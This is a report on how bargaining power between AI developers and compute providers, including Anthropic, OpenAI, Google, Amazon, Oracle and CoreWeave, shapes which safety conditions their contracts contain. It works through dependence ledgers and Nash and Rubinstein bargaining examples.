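# Bargaining power and the enforcement of safety conditions between AI developers and compute providers

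## What is a safety condition in a compute contract?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models need enormous amounts of computing power, and many rent at least part of it. In this report, a company that does so is a developer, and a company that rents the power to it is a compute provider, or "provider". A safety condition is a term in their contract that makes supply depend on how the developer builds, tests, secures or deploys its models, or that requires the provider to protect those models. Ordinary cloud contracts already contain simple versions, mostly lists of forbidden uses and promises about data security.

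Suppose a developer rents a cluster of linked computers for three years, under a contract that lets the provider take the cluster back if the developer's models cause serious harm. In the second year, a criminal uses one of the models to break into a hospital's network. The provider thinks the clause applies. The developer answers that the criminal caused the harm, and that taking back the cluster would cut off thousands of blameless customers. The two companies may have agreed to let the provider, a court or a government agency decide whether this counts as harm, or they may never have settled who decides. Elon Musk has claimed that SpaceX has roughly this right over a data centre it leases to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, but Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found it unclear whether the contract includes it.

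### From the chip maker to the developer

Compute, or computing capacity, is the amount of calculation that a set of machines can do. Developers use it for research, training (the long computation that produces a model) and inference (running the finished model for users). Most of this work runs on AI accelerators, specialised chips that analysts often count in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents and Anthropic's at about 1.2 million, both with wide margins of error. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for that date, roughly the power that 1.5 million American homes draw.

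Neither company owns much of this hardware. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave (a firm that specialises in renting out AI chips) and others. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) attribute renting to the large upfront cost of a data centre and the lower cost of running each chip when a company runs many in one place. Training a large model also required many chips in one place, at least with the methods in use when they wrote, so a developer could not assemble a cluster from spare machines around the world.

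Compute reaches the developer through a chain of companies. A chip maker such as Nvidia or AMD supplies the accelerators. A data-centre owner provides the land, building, power, cooling and network connections. A cloud company runs the chips there and rents out remote access to them. The developer rents that access, trains its models, and usually sells the use of those models to its own customers.

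One company often fills several of these roles. Google makes accelerators, owns data centres, rents out compute and builds the Gemini models. SpaceX develops models and rents capacity to Google. Epoch AI notes that the largest cloud companies do not own all the chips they use, and that Anthropic planned to buy many of Google's accelerators, called TPUs, in 2026. Ownership is still concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

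A contract binds only its parties, so the reach of a safety condition depends on who supplies the compute. When Google's own laboratory trains a model on Google's machines, there is no outside provider to set a condition. If a cloud company rents its building from someone else, a safety condition in the lease binds only the cloud company, and the developer isn't bound until the cloud company writes the same condition into their contract. Where the provider also sells models, the developer is renting from a competitor and has reason to wonder whether that competitor's safety concerns are commercially motivated.

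### Conditions on the developer, on the provider and on both

Most people think of safety conditions as conditions on the developer. The developer might promise to test each model for dangerous abilities before release, prevent customers from using its models in certain ways, report serious incidents, or let outside auditors check that it has done these things.

> *This clause is an invented example.* The Developer shall not release a model it trained on the Cluster until an evaluator from Schedule 2 has tested the model for the hazards in Schedule 3. The Developer shall report any serious incident involving the model to the Provider within 72 hours.

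Of these promises, the ban on certain uses is routine. Providers publish an acceptable use policy, a standard list of forbidden uses that customers accept when they sign. The list from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is six short lines. One of them forbids customers to promote violence, terrorism or "other serious harm", a phrase AWS does not define. CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* is longer. It forbids mining cryptocurrency without written permission and obliges customers to report suspected violations. Both companies last updated these lists in 2021, before the present generation of AI models. The lists cover what people do with the machines but do not cover how a developer should build a model, so a developer could obey either list in full and still release an untested model.

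Other conditions bind the provider. The most important concerns model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so the provider's locks and firewalls matter for safety as well as commercial secrecy. Developers also want the provider to stay out of their data and to give notice before cutting off their access.

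> *This clause is invented.* The Provider shall not read or copy the Developer's model weights, shall encrypt them in storage, and shall give the Developer 30 days' written notice before it withdraws any part of the Cluster.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, contains terms close to these. It forbids CoreWeave from accessing or disclosing the files OpenAI keeps on its machines unless law or a binding official demand compels it. This covers model weights, since the definition includes anything OpenAI creates or stores there. CoreWeave must protect the data at least as strictly as its own, tell OpenAI about security incidents, and get OpenAI's approval before handing any core part of the service to an outside subcontractor. OpenAI must secure the software and accounts it controls. In its standard customer agreement, AWS commits only to "reasonable and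 appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content.

The two kinds of condition are in tension. A provider that promises not to read its customer's data gives up the most direct way to learn whether the customer tests its models, though it can still see cruder information, such as how much compute a job uses.

A government rule can bind both the developer and the compute provider, and their contract then applies the rule to their dealings with each other. The usual model comes from banking, where know-your-customer rules require a bank to establish who its clients are. For AI, such rules often apply above a set amount of compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how the European Union's AI Act places extra duties, including risk assessment and reporting of serious incidents, on developers whose models took more than 10^25 operations (single steps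 of arithmetic) to train.

> *This clause is invented.* If the law requires the Developer to notify an authority before a training run, the Provider shall not make the Cluster available for that run until the Developer has shown proof that it did so. Each party shall keep records of the run and hand them to that authority on lawful demand.

A condition that only requires compliance with the law depends on that law staying in force. In October 2023 the United States issued Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report very large training runs and American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The White House revoked it in January 2025. The invented clause above would have stopped imposing the order's duties that day. If the parties had written those duties into the contract in full, they would still have owed them to each other.

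### The sanctions, from a question to termination

A condition also needs a consequence for breach. Providers have several to choose from, and in rising order of severity they are:

1. Query: the provider asks the developer to explain something, and work on the cluster goes on.
2. Audit: the provider, or an outside firm, examines test results, records or systems.
3. Throttling: the provider slows the developer's access or reduces the number of chips it can use, so that training and service continue at a lower rate.
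4. Suspension: the provider stops access for a time, while the contract stays in force.
5. Termination: the provider ends the contract, and the developer has to move its work elsewhere or stop it.

Heim and colleagues also mention fines, which could fall almost anywhere on this scale depending on their size. Cloud companies already use some of the milder steps. When AWS reasonably believes that a customer's content breaks the law or AWS's terms, it notifies the customer and may ask for the content to be removed. After two business days, it may remove the content itself or suspend the service. Google Cloud sends warnings, suspends projects whose owners do not respond in time, and hears appeals. It says it tries not to disrupt customers' critical work, but it may skip the warning in a security emergency. Providers designed these procedures to deal with stolen passwords and spam, and they may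 not work the same way for a customer with a million chips.

The cost of a suspension to the developer also depends on the contract. Under the standard AWS agreement, a suspended customer still owes the fees it incurs during the suspension. Under OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave, OpenAI does not owe fees for the lost service unless its breach was the sole reason for an official order to suspend.

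The contract also determines who judges whether a breach has occurred, which was the open question in the hospital case. Under the standard terms of both AWS and CoreWeave, the provider decides first and the customer can only dispute the decision afterwards. AWS may suspend a customer immediately if it can "reasonably determine" that the customer's use poses a security risk to anyone. It may terminate the agreement if the customer has not fixed the problem within 30 days, or for any reason on 30 days' notice. CoreWeave's published policy lets the company suspend or terminate in its "good faith discretion", even if the customer did not intend the violation.

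CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI is quite different from its public terms. CoreWeave may suspend service only for a law-enforcement or court order, a binding demand from a regulator, an outage that both sides have planned, an event beyond its control, or unpaid bills. If OpenAI or its users break the acceptable use policy, CoreWeave may not terminate. Its sole remedy is an indemnity, meaning that OpenAI covers CoreWeave's losses when a third party brings a claim against CoreWeave. The contract's general limit on liability does not apply to this indemnity, so the sum could be large. But in the hospital case the machines would keep running, and CoreWeave would have a remedy only if the hospital or somebody else brought a claim against it. A small customer on the public terms has no such protection. Most of the difference seems to come from what OpenAI could demand in a negotiation.

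### Four roles for providers, and why a contract is different

Heim and colleagues give the best-known account of what providers could do for AI safety, but they say little about such negotiations. They propose that governments use providers as intermediaries, much as governments use banks against money laundering and airlines for passenger security, and they describe four roles. As securer, the provider protects models and data from theft and sabotage. As record keeper, it stores basic information about who used how much compute, which helps investigators after an accident. As verifier, it actively checks what customers are doing, for instance whether one that claims to be training several small models is training one large one. As enforcer, it limits or refuses compute to customers that break the rules. Heim and colleagues separate verifying from enforcing because a provider might act on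 a police tip about a breach its own checks had missed, and because a breach it does find may call for a report to the authorities instead of a cut-off.

The paper proposes regulation, but states that it is not a blueprint ready for use. Its main case study was Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. The paper adds that providers could put safety conditions in their terms of service without waiting for a government to act. This is harder without a law, because a provider that wants outside audits has to get the developer to agree to them, and the developer may want a lower price in return or may refuse. A bank doesn't have to negotiate identity checks with a client, because every other bank has to make the same checks. A developer that wants better protection for its model weights also has to bargain for it with the provider.

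In the economics of bargaining, the joint surplus is the total gain the two sides make from dealing with each other, which the price then divides between them. A side's disagreement payoff is what it receives while no agreement is in force, such as what a provider earns from a cluster that stands idle during the talks. Its outside option is what it can get by leaving the negotiation for good and dealing with someone else. Its bargaining weight is its share of the gain over the disagreement payoffs. A threat is credible if the side making it would still want to carry it out when the time came. A provider may therefore have no credible threat to take back a cluster if doing so would lose it its largest customer.

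## How much do developers and compute providers depend on each other?

A provider depends more on a developer that brings in more revenue and is harder to replace. Likewise, a developer's dependence on a provider rises with how much computing power it gets from the provider and how hard it would be to get it elsewhere. Sociologists developed a method for describing such relationships decades ago, and it doesn't require a model of bargaining.

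### Power as the other side's dependence

Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that power is a property of a relationship and does not belong to one person or company. In his account, A has power over B exactly as far as B depends on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

One party depends more on another when it places more value on what the other supplies, and less when it can more easily get the same thing elsewhere. A developer that needs a million chips isn't very dependent on its provider if five others could supply them next week.

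The equation also applies in reverse, so two companies can have great power over each other. Emerson called a relationship balanced when the two dependencies are equal, so the term covers two firms that would barely be affected by losing each other as well as two that would both go bankrupt.

*Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption* (Tiziana Casciaro and Mikołaj Piskorski, 2005) uses two measures for each pair. Mutual dependence is the sum of each side's dependence on the other, and power imbalance is the difference between the two. The numbers below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10.

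| Developer's dependence | Provider's dependence | Mutual dependence (sum) | Imbalance (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 17 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 11 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The top and bottom rows have the same imbalance, but only in the top row would a break do serious damage to both sides.

Casciaro and Piskorski tested the distinction between mutual dependence and imbalance on mergers between American public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. According to an older theory, companies buy the suppliers and customers they depend on to get control of them. Casciaro and Piskorski estimated how much each industry depended on each of the others, based on how much the two traded and how concentrated the other industry was. Mergers were more common where mutual dependence was high and less common where the imbalance was large. Their explanation for the second result is that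 the weaker side would like to merge, but the stronger side already gets good terms and has little reason to give them up. A merger is a much bigger step than a contract clause, and little can be inferred about any one pair of firms from industry averages. Still, the study gives a good reason to record the size of the dependence and its balance separately.

### A ledger for compute contracts

Neither paper offers a unit for measuring dependence on a data centre. Seven facts cover most of it, though, and many of them appear in company filings. Four concern the developer:

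- the share of its capacity that comes from one provider
- the months it would need to replace that capacity
- how much of its software works well on only one type of chip
- its take-or-pay debts, meaning what it must pay for capacity whether or not it uses it

The other three concern the provider:

- the share of its revenue that comes from one customer
- the months it would need to re-let the machines
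- the debt it has secured on the contract, where a lender is relying on the developer's payments

Take-or-pay debts make it expensive for a developer to switch providers, because it would be paying for both the old machines and the new ones. They also protect the provider, but only while the developer can pay.

### Anthropic with Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Anthropic filed a registration statement, the document American companies must publish before they sell shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. It amended the statement on 2 and 10 November. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists these minimum commitments from the October version. The yearly averages are each commitment's total divided by its length in years.

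| Provider | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | about $16 billion |
| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | about $7 billion |

A week later Anthropic raised the Google figure to $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is still less than 14% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic then said it had committed to all its suppliers. These shares are based on committed spending because Anthropic does not publish how much of its current capacity each provider supplies.

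Anthropic's spending is more concentrated by type of chip than by provider. Anthropic has also agreed to pay about $161.2 billion to lease TPUs through Broadcom, a chip company that helps Google design them. Together with the Google contract, nearly a third of the money Anthropic has committed pays for this one type of chip. Anthropic uses four types of chip and has built software that distributes work among them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as a way to reduce its dependence on any one supplier. Even so, *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors that moving its work to other providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming".

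The law firm BCLP argues in *Where Dependence Sits* (2026) that moving training to different chips takes a lot of work and may reduce performance, because engineers tune a family of models to the chips they train it on. It says moving inference is somewhat easier. BCLP offers no measurements, but if it is right, having four types of chip would help Anthropic keep serving customers after losing a provider more than it would help resume an interrupted training run.

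Replacing a provider's compute could take a developer more than a year. Anthropic buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). It can get some much sooner if it pays more. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term commitments, about half of its compute bill for the quarter. The extra cost was one of the main reasons it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Much of the short-term compute may have come from SpaceX, whose largest customer, identified by Bloomberg as Anthropic, paid it almost the same amount as those purchases that quarter, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). So the purchases may show only that one provider had machines to spare.

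Under its take-or-pay contract with Amazon, Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum, and it can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. The Google contract has similar terms. Anthropic can leave the Microsoft contract if Microsoft breaches it, and it can drop any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

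The three providers depend on Anthropic to different degrees. An average year of Anthropic's minimum payments would equal roughly a quarter of Google Cloud's 2025 revenue of about $59 billion, and around 9% of AWS's revenue of about $129 billion. As a share of the parent company's total revenue, the payments would be about 4% for Alphabet and under 2% for Amazon. For Microsoft, they would be around 2% of total revenue in the year to June 2025. These comparisons are rough because the payments will start low and the cloud businesses are growing quickly.

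The cloud companies could probably re-let their machines quickly in the present market. Anthropic says that customers want more compute than it can get, and all three companies could use the machines for their own AI work. Special-purpose sites, such as the Rainier campus that Amazon has dedicated to Anthropic's models, are harder to re-let. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA considers TPUs harder to re-lease than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). The same is probably true of Amazon's own accelerator, Trainium.

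Broadcom carries much of the risk on debt secured by Anthropic's payments. In one deal, banks and investors are financing a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can sell the equipment, and Broadcom makes up any gap between the sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. For example, if $50 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $16.25 billion. Its maximum liability under the deal could reach about $43 billion. Google, Amazon and Microsoft can borrow against large businesses apart from Anthropic.

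Anthropic is also trying to depend less on the three cloud companies. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and places them in dedicated data centres. Partners secure the land and power and run the buildings, although the press often describes the data centres as Anthropic's own. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment, but by June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Some of its power and data-centre arrangements run for 20 years, with take-or-pay terms. The plan would make Anthropic less dependent on companies that sell competing models, but it commits Anthropic to long-term payments to landlords, power suppliers and chip owners.

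### Why the published totals differ

The October filing left the total of Anthropic's commitments blank, so journalists added up different parts of those commitments. On the same day in Fortune, Forlini gave a figure of up to $567 billion and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gave one of as much as $750 billion. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* used an earlier figure from a confidential draft that Reuters had seen.

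| Total | Given by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | CNA | Deals with six partners in the confidential draft |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of long-term commitments, plus $125–150 billion of TPU capacity due from 2028 to 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | Every deal with a stated amount in the October filing, including the later TPU capacity |
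| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Anthropic's own total on 2 November, including deals it does not describe |

Six amounts add up to the $518 billion: $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX's AI unit and about $20 billion for AMD. The first four make up 80% of the total, which matches the share that Anthropic described as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

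Forlini dates the $417 billion in deals to 31 December 2025, but Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports $54.6 billion in non-cancelable commitments on that date and a total that passed $417 billion in early 2026. Reuters' date fits the filing better, because the filing also shows $54.6 billion for the end of 2025. It also explains why Forlini's total is low, since Anthropic signed or enlarged several large contracts later in 2026.

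Kahn's $475 billion matches the sum of the contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda. Adding the Broadcom leases brings the total to about $637 billion. The remaining $113 billion may include part of the future TPU supply, but the published figures do not show whether it does.

Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion is the best one to use for the ledger, but it leaves out another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under deals without a fixed price, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes. The total also includes $213.8 billion that depends on termination rights or unmet conditions, such as a supplier finding the money to build, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Subtracting that $213.8 billion leaves roughly $680 billion of firmer commitments.

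Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its total commitments to $900.9 billion on 10 November, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Without further growth or new investment, its commitments for the coming year would take all of its revenue.

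### OpenAI with Microsoft and Oracle

OpenAI has not published a registration statement, so most information about its finances has to come from its suppliers. One exception is a set of OpenAI accounts that Cape Fear Advisors discusses in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In those accounts, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (what it spends on serving customers) and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs went to Microsoft, which is an unusually large share for a company of that size to pay one supplier.

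Microsoft has a lot at stake too. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new compute contracts. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft reported a commercial backlog (contracted revenue not yet earned) of about $625 billion, of which OpenAI accounted for around 45%. OpenAI's share of Microsoft's current revenue is much smaller, so Microsoft could survive losing OpenAI as a customer, though investors would notice. According to BCLP, Microsoft also has rights to use OpenAI's technology until 2032, so it would keep something of value if the two companies fell out over compute.

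Oracle is more exposed. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years, starting in 2027. Oracle's backlog at the end of November 2025 was $523 billion, so this one customer may account for more than half of it. The contract would bring in an average of about $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's total revenue of $57 billion in the year to May 2025. Oracle has to build the data centres before most of that money arrives. In February 2026 it announced plans to raise $45–50 billion during the year by borrowing and selling shares.

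OpenAI would also find Oracle hard to replace. The two companies have agreed on 4.5 gigawatts of new capacity, more than twice what OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. But Oracle is already spending money on the new sites, while OpenAI is running on other companies' machines until they open.

### CoreWeave and its largest customers

CoreWeave rents out Nvidia chips and has no other large business. Its March 2025 IPO prospectus showed that Microsoft provided 62% of its revenue in 2024, and that its two largest customers together provided 77%. By the second quarter of 2025, Microsoft's share had risen to about 71%.

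Between March and September 2025, CoreWeave also signed contracts worth up to $22.4 billion with OpenAI, more than half of it in March, and up to $14.2 billion with Meta. In autumn 2025 it told investors that no customer made up more than about 35% of its backlog, compared with 85% at the start of the year. This is an improvement, but the backlog is future revenue that CoreWeave has to borrow to earn. In July 2025, it took out a $2.6 billion loan to buy equipment for its contract with OpenAI. If a customer like that stopped paying, CoreWeave would need to find a new customer before it ran short of money to repay the loan.

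Nvidia's chips suit many customers, so CoreWeave could probably find a new tenant faster than the owner of a building full of TPUs could. That depends on demand staying high and lenders staying patient. In October 2026, Elon Musk claimed that debt markets had almost closed to companies that rely on AI data centres for their revenue, and he predicted that many of the smaller compute providers would fail. Musk isn't neutral, because his own company competes with them, but Anthropic warned the following month that some of its providers depend on outside financing and might deliver late or not at all if they lost it.

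The customers have much less to lose. Microsoft has its own data centres around the world. OpenAI's CoreWeave contracts are worth about 4% of what it has reportedly promised Microsoft and Oracle.

### Which relationships are mutual?

The table below gives a judgement on each relationship. Microsoft appears as both a provider and a developer because it also rents from CoreWeave and builds models.

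| Developer and provider | Developer would lose | Provider would lose | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Google | much | a fair amount | mutual, in Google's favour |
| Anthropic and Amazon | much | a fair amount | mutual, in Amazon's favour |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | some | little | weak on both sides, slightly in Microsoft's favour |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | much | much | mutual, slightly in Microsoft's favour |
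| OpenAI and Oracle | much | very much | mutual, in OpenAI's favour |
| Microsoft and CoreWeave | little | very much | one-sided, in Microsoft's favour |
| OpenAI and CoreWeave | little | much | one-sided, in OpenAI's favour |

The Amazon row is the hardest to classify. Judged on revenue alone, the relationship would be one-sided, because Amazon could lose Anthropic without much trouble. The Rainier campus makes it closer to mutual, since Amazon has set aside the whole site for Anthropic and would have to find another use for it. The OpenAI and CoreWeave rows are also less certain than Anthropic's, because they rest on figures from 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose almost fivefold in the first half of 2026, and the other companies' figures may have changed as fast.

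Google and Amazon plausibly hold the advantage over Anthropic, because they have its take-or-pay promises and plenty of other income. The case is much less convincing for Oracle and CoreWeave, which have borrowed heavily against promises that depend on their customers' ability to pay. Some observers still think that suppliers hold the advantage everywhere. Veni Dhir, an investor quoted in Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026), calls the infrastructure companies "the biggest guaranteed winners".

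## When both sides need the deal, which safety conditions get agreed?

In standard economic models of bargaining, the stronger side in a compute negotiation can expect a better price, but its strength doesn't determine which safety conditions go into the contract. If both companies gain from a deal and can adjust the price freely, they include a condition whenever it is worth more to one of them than it costs the other. Some of the assumptions behind this result are doubtful for compute contracts.

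### Dividing the gain

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should each expect to get when both can gain by cooperating. He assumed that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about what the other wants. He listed properties a reasonable answer should have. No other available deal should be better for both people. If their positions are interchangeable, they should gain equally. Removing deals they would not have chosen should not change the answer. He also treated the scale for measuring each person's satisfaction as arbitrary.

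Only one rule has all these properties. The two sides choose the deal that makes the product of their gains as large as possible:

(developer's payoff − its disagreement payoff) × (provider's payoff − its disagreement payoff)

Suppose a cluster is worth $100 million a month to a developer and costs a provider $40 million a month to supply. The joint surplus is $60 million a month. While the two sides are still negotiating, the developer earns $20 million a month on an older cluster, and the provider earns $25 million a month by renting out the new machines by the day. These disagreement payoffs total $45 million, so a deal would add $15 million a month to what the two sides earn without one.

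If the price is p, the developer's gain is 100 − p − 20, or 80 − p, and the provider's gain is p − 40 − 25, or p − 65. Any price between 65 and 80 is better for both than continuing to negotiate. The product of the gains is 50 at a price of either 70 or 75, and it peaks at 56.25 at a price of 72.5, where each side gains 7.5. At that price, the developer ends up with 27.5 and the provider with 32.5.

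The provider gets more in total because it was doing better during the talks. If the developer had no older cluster and earned nothing while it waited, the price would rise to 82.5.

Later economists dropped the assumption of equal skill by giving each side a bargaining weight, with the two weights adding up to 1. They raised each side's gain to the power of its weight before multiplying the gains together. If the provider's weight is 0.8, it takes 80% of the combined gain of 15. The price rises to 77, leaving the developer with 23 and the provider with 37.

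### Where bargaining weight comes from

Nash's formula doesn't describe the haggling, so it can't explain why one side would have more weight. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the haggling as two players taking turns to propose how to divide a prize. A player who refuses a proposal makes the next one, a round later. They can go on forever, but delay makes the prize worth less to both. Player 1 values a prize that arrives one round later at a fraction d1 of its present value, and player 2 at a fraction d2. A patient player's fraction is close to 1.

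To find the outcome, call player 1's share x when player 1 proposes, and player 2's share y when player 2 proposes. Player 2 will accept any offer at least as good as waiting a round and then getting y, so player 1 offers exactly that: 1 − x = d2 × y. By the same reasoning, player 2 offers 1 − y = d1 × x. Solving the two equations gives

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

Suppose a month's delay reduces the value of the prize by 1% for the provider and 4% for the developer, perhaps because a rival is about to release a better model. If the provider makes the first offer, it gets 0.04 / 0.0496, or about 81% of the prize. If the developer goes first, the provider still gets about 80%. The provider's weight of 0.8 therefore corresponds to a developer roughly four times as impatient as the provider.

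Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) connected the two approaches in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* by showing that the result of alternating offers approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle in each round becomes very small. They also studied a version in which the players don't mind delay but fear that something will end the talks, such as another customer taking the cluster. When that fear matters much more than delay, the bargaining weights move towards equality. Patience therefore helps a provider less when its customer mainly worries about losing the machines.

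How much patience helps also depends on the kind of cost that delay imposes. Rubinstein considered players who each lose a fixed sum per round instead of a percentage. If the provider loses 3 a month in interest and the developer loses 2, the developer takes the whole prize when it proposes first. When the provider proposes first, it keeps only 2. It is hard to believe that such a small difference in costs would decide almost everything in a real negotiation, so it is safer to conclude that patience helps than to predict by how much. Providers are also not always the more patient side, since CoreWeave and Oracle have borrowed heavily to build for their customers.

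### Adding a safety condition

Suppose the provider wants an outside evaluator to test each model before release. Testing would cost the developer 6 a month and be worth 10 to the provider, perhaps because it reduces the risk of lawsuits and bad publicity. The joint surplus rises from 60 to 64, and the gain over the disagreement payoffs rises from 15 to 19. With equal weights, each side gets 9.5 of that gain. The two companies agree to the condition and lower the price to 64.5.

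If testing is worth only 4 to the provider, it reduces the joint surplus to 58. No price could then make both companies better off than they would be without it, so they leave testing out of the deal. The table shows what each side would get in every case.

| Condition | Provider's weight | Price | Developer gets | Provider gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| Worth 10 to the provider | 0.5 | 64.5 | 29.5 | 34.5 |
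| Worth 4 to the provider | 0.5 | 67.5 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| None | 0.8 | 77 | 23 | 37 |
| Worth 10 to the provider | 0.8 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 40.2 |
| Worth 4 to the provider | 0.8 | 71.4 | 22.6 | 35.4 |

A provider with a weight of 0.8 gets the same condition as a provider with a weight of 0.5, and neither gets the condition that costs more than it is worth. Only the discount for the testing differs, at 6.8 from the stronger provider and 8 from the evenly matched one. In general, a provider with weight w gives a discount of w × 6 + (1 − w) × 10. The discount never falls below 6, so even a very strong provider covers the developer's costs.

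The reasoning goes back to Nash, who noted that when the two sides can pay each other, they choose the terms with the largest total gain and use money to divide it.

The same reasoning applies to conditions on the provider, with the roles reversed. Suppose stricter protection of the developer's model weights costs the provider 3 and is worth 8 to the developer. They agree to it, and the price rises by 5.5 if their bargaining weights are equal, or by 7 if the provider's bargaining weight is 0.8.

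This could also explain the limits on suspension in CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI. OpenAI may have got them because it was the stronger side, or because it valued them more than they cost CoreWeave and accepted a higher price in return. The contract's wording alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Alternatives elsewhere

The 20 and 25 in the example are disagreement payoffs, but economists have often used outside options instead in the Nash formula. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) treats the two separately, building on the 1986 paper with Wolinsky.

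Suppose neither side earns anything during the talks. The developer could leave for a deal with another provider worth 20, and the provider could leave for another customer worth 25. If the two are equally patient, they split the surplus of 60 evenly, getting 30 each at a price of 70. Neither can credibly threaten to leave, because the developer would be giving up 30 to get 20, and the provider 30 to get 25. An outside option affects the price only if it is worth more than 30. If the developer's alternative were worth 35, the provider would have to match it, and the price would fall to 65.

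The same two numbers produce a price of 72.5 or 70, depending on when the companies would receive the money. If a rival's offer to the developer improves from 20 to 28, the price doesn't change, but an extra 8 a month from machines the developer already has would lower it by 4 in the original example. Running its models on several providers' chips may therefore help Anthropic more than having many mediocre offers would.

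An outside option also affects who benefits from a safety condition. If the developer's alternative is worth 35, the provider has to leave the developer 35 with or without testing. The companies still agree to testing, but the price falls only from 65 to 59, just enough to cover the developer's cost of testing. The provider keeps the whole net gain of 4.

The rule depends on when a player can leave. In the survey's main version, which it compares to bargaining face to face, a player can leave only after hearing an offer and refusing it, so the other player always has a last chance to improve the terms. If a player can instead leave right after the other side refuses, as on the telephone, the model has several possible outcomes, and in some of them a threat to leave works. Binmore, Prouix and colleagues (1995), in *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities*, studied a harsher game. One player names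 a claim while the other, at the same moment, either names a claim or leaves for a fixed payment. If the claims add up to more than the prize, both get nothing, and that risk can make a modest but certain payment attractive.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the rule on people in *An outside option experiment*. One prediction was that improving a bargainer's alternative makes no difference to the final deal until the bargainer would prefer to leave. This did well compared with the conventional prediction that every improvement in the alternative gets the bargainer a better deal.

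Later experiments suggest some caution about both. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), subjects earned their disagreement payoffs, the amounts they would receive if they made no deal. About a quarter of the time, one subject's disagreement payoff was more than half of the prize, so an equal split would have left that subject worse off than no deal. Subjects still made less use of a strong position than theory predicts. Companies with lawyers and lenders may be less drawn to equal splits than laboratory subjects.

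### When the price cannot move

Bargaining power can determine whether a deal includes a safety condition when the price is fixed by the provider's list price or by a multi-year contract.

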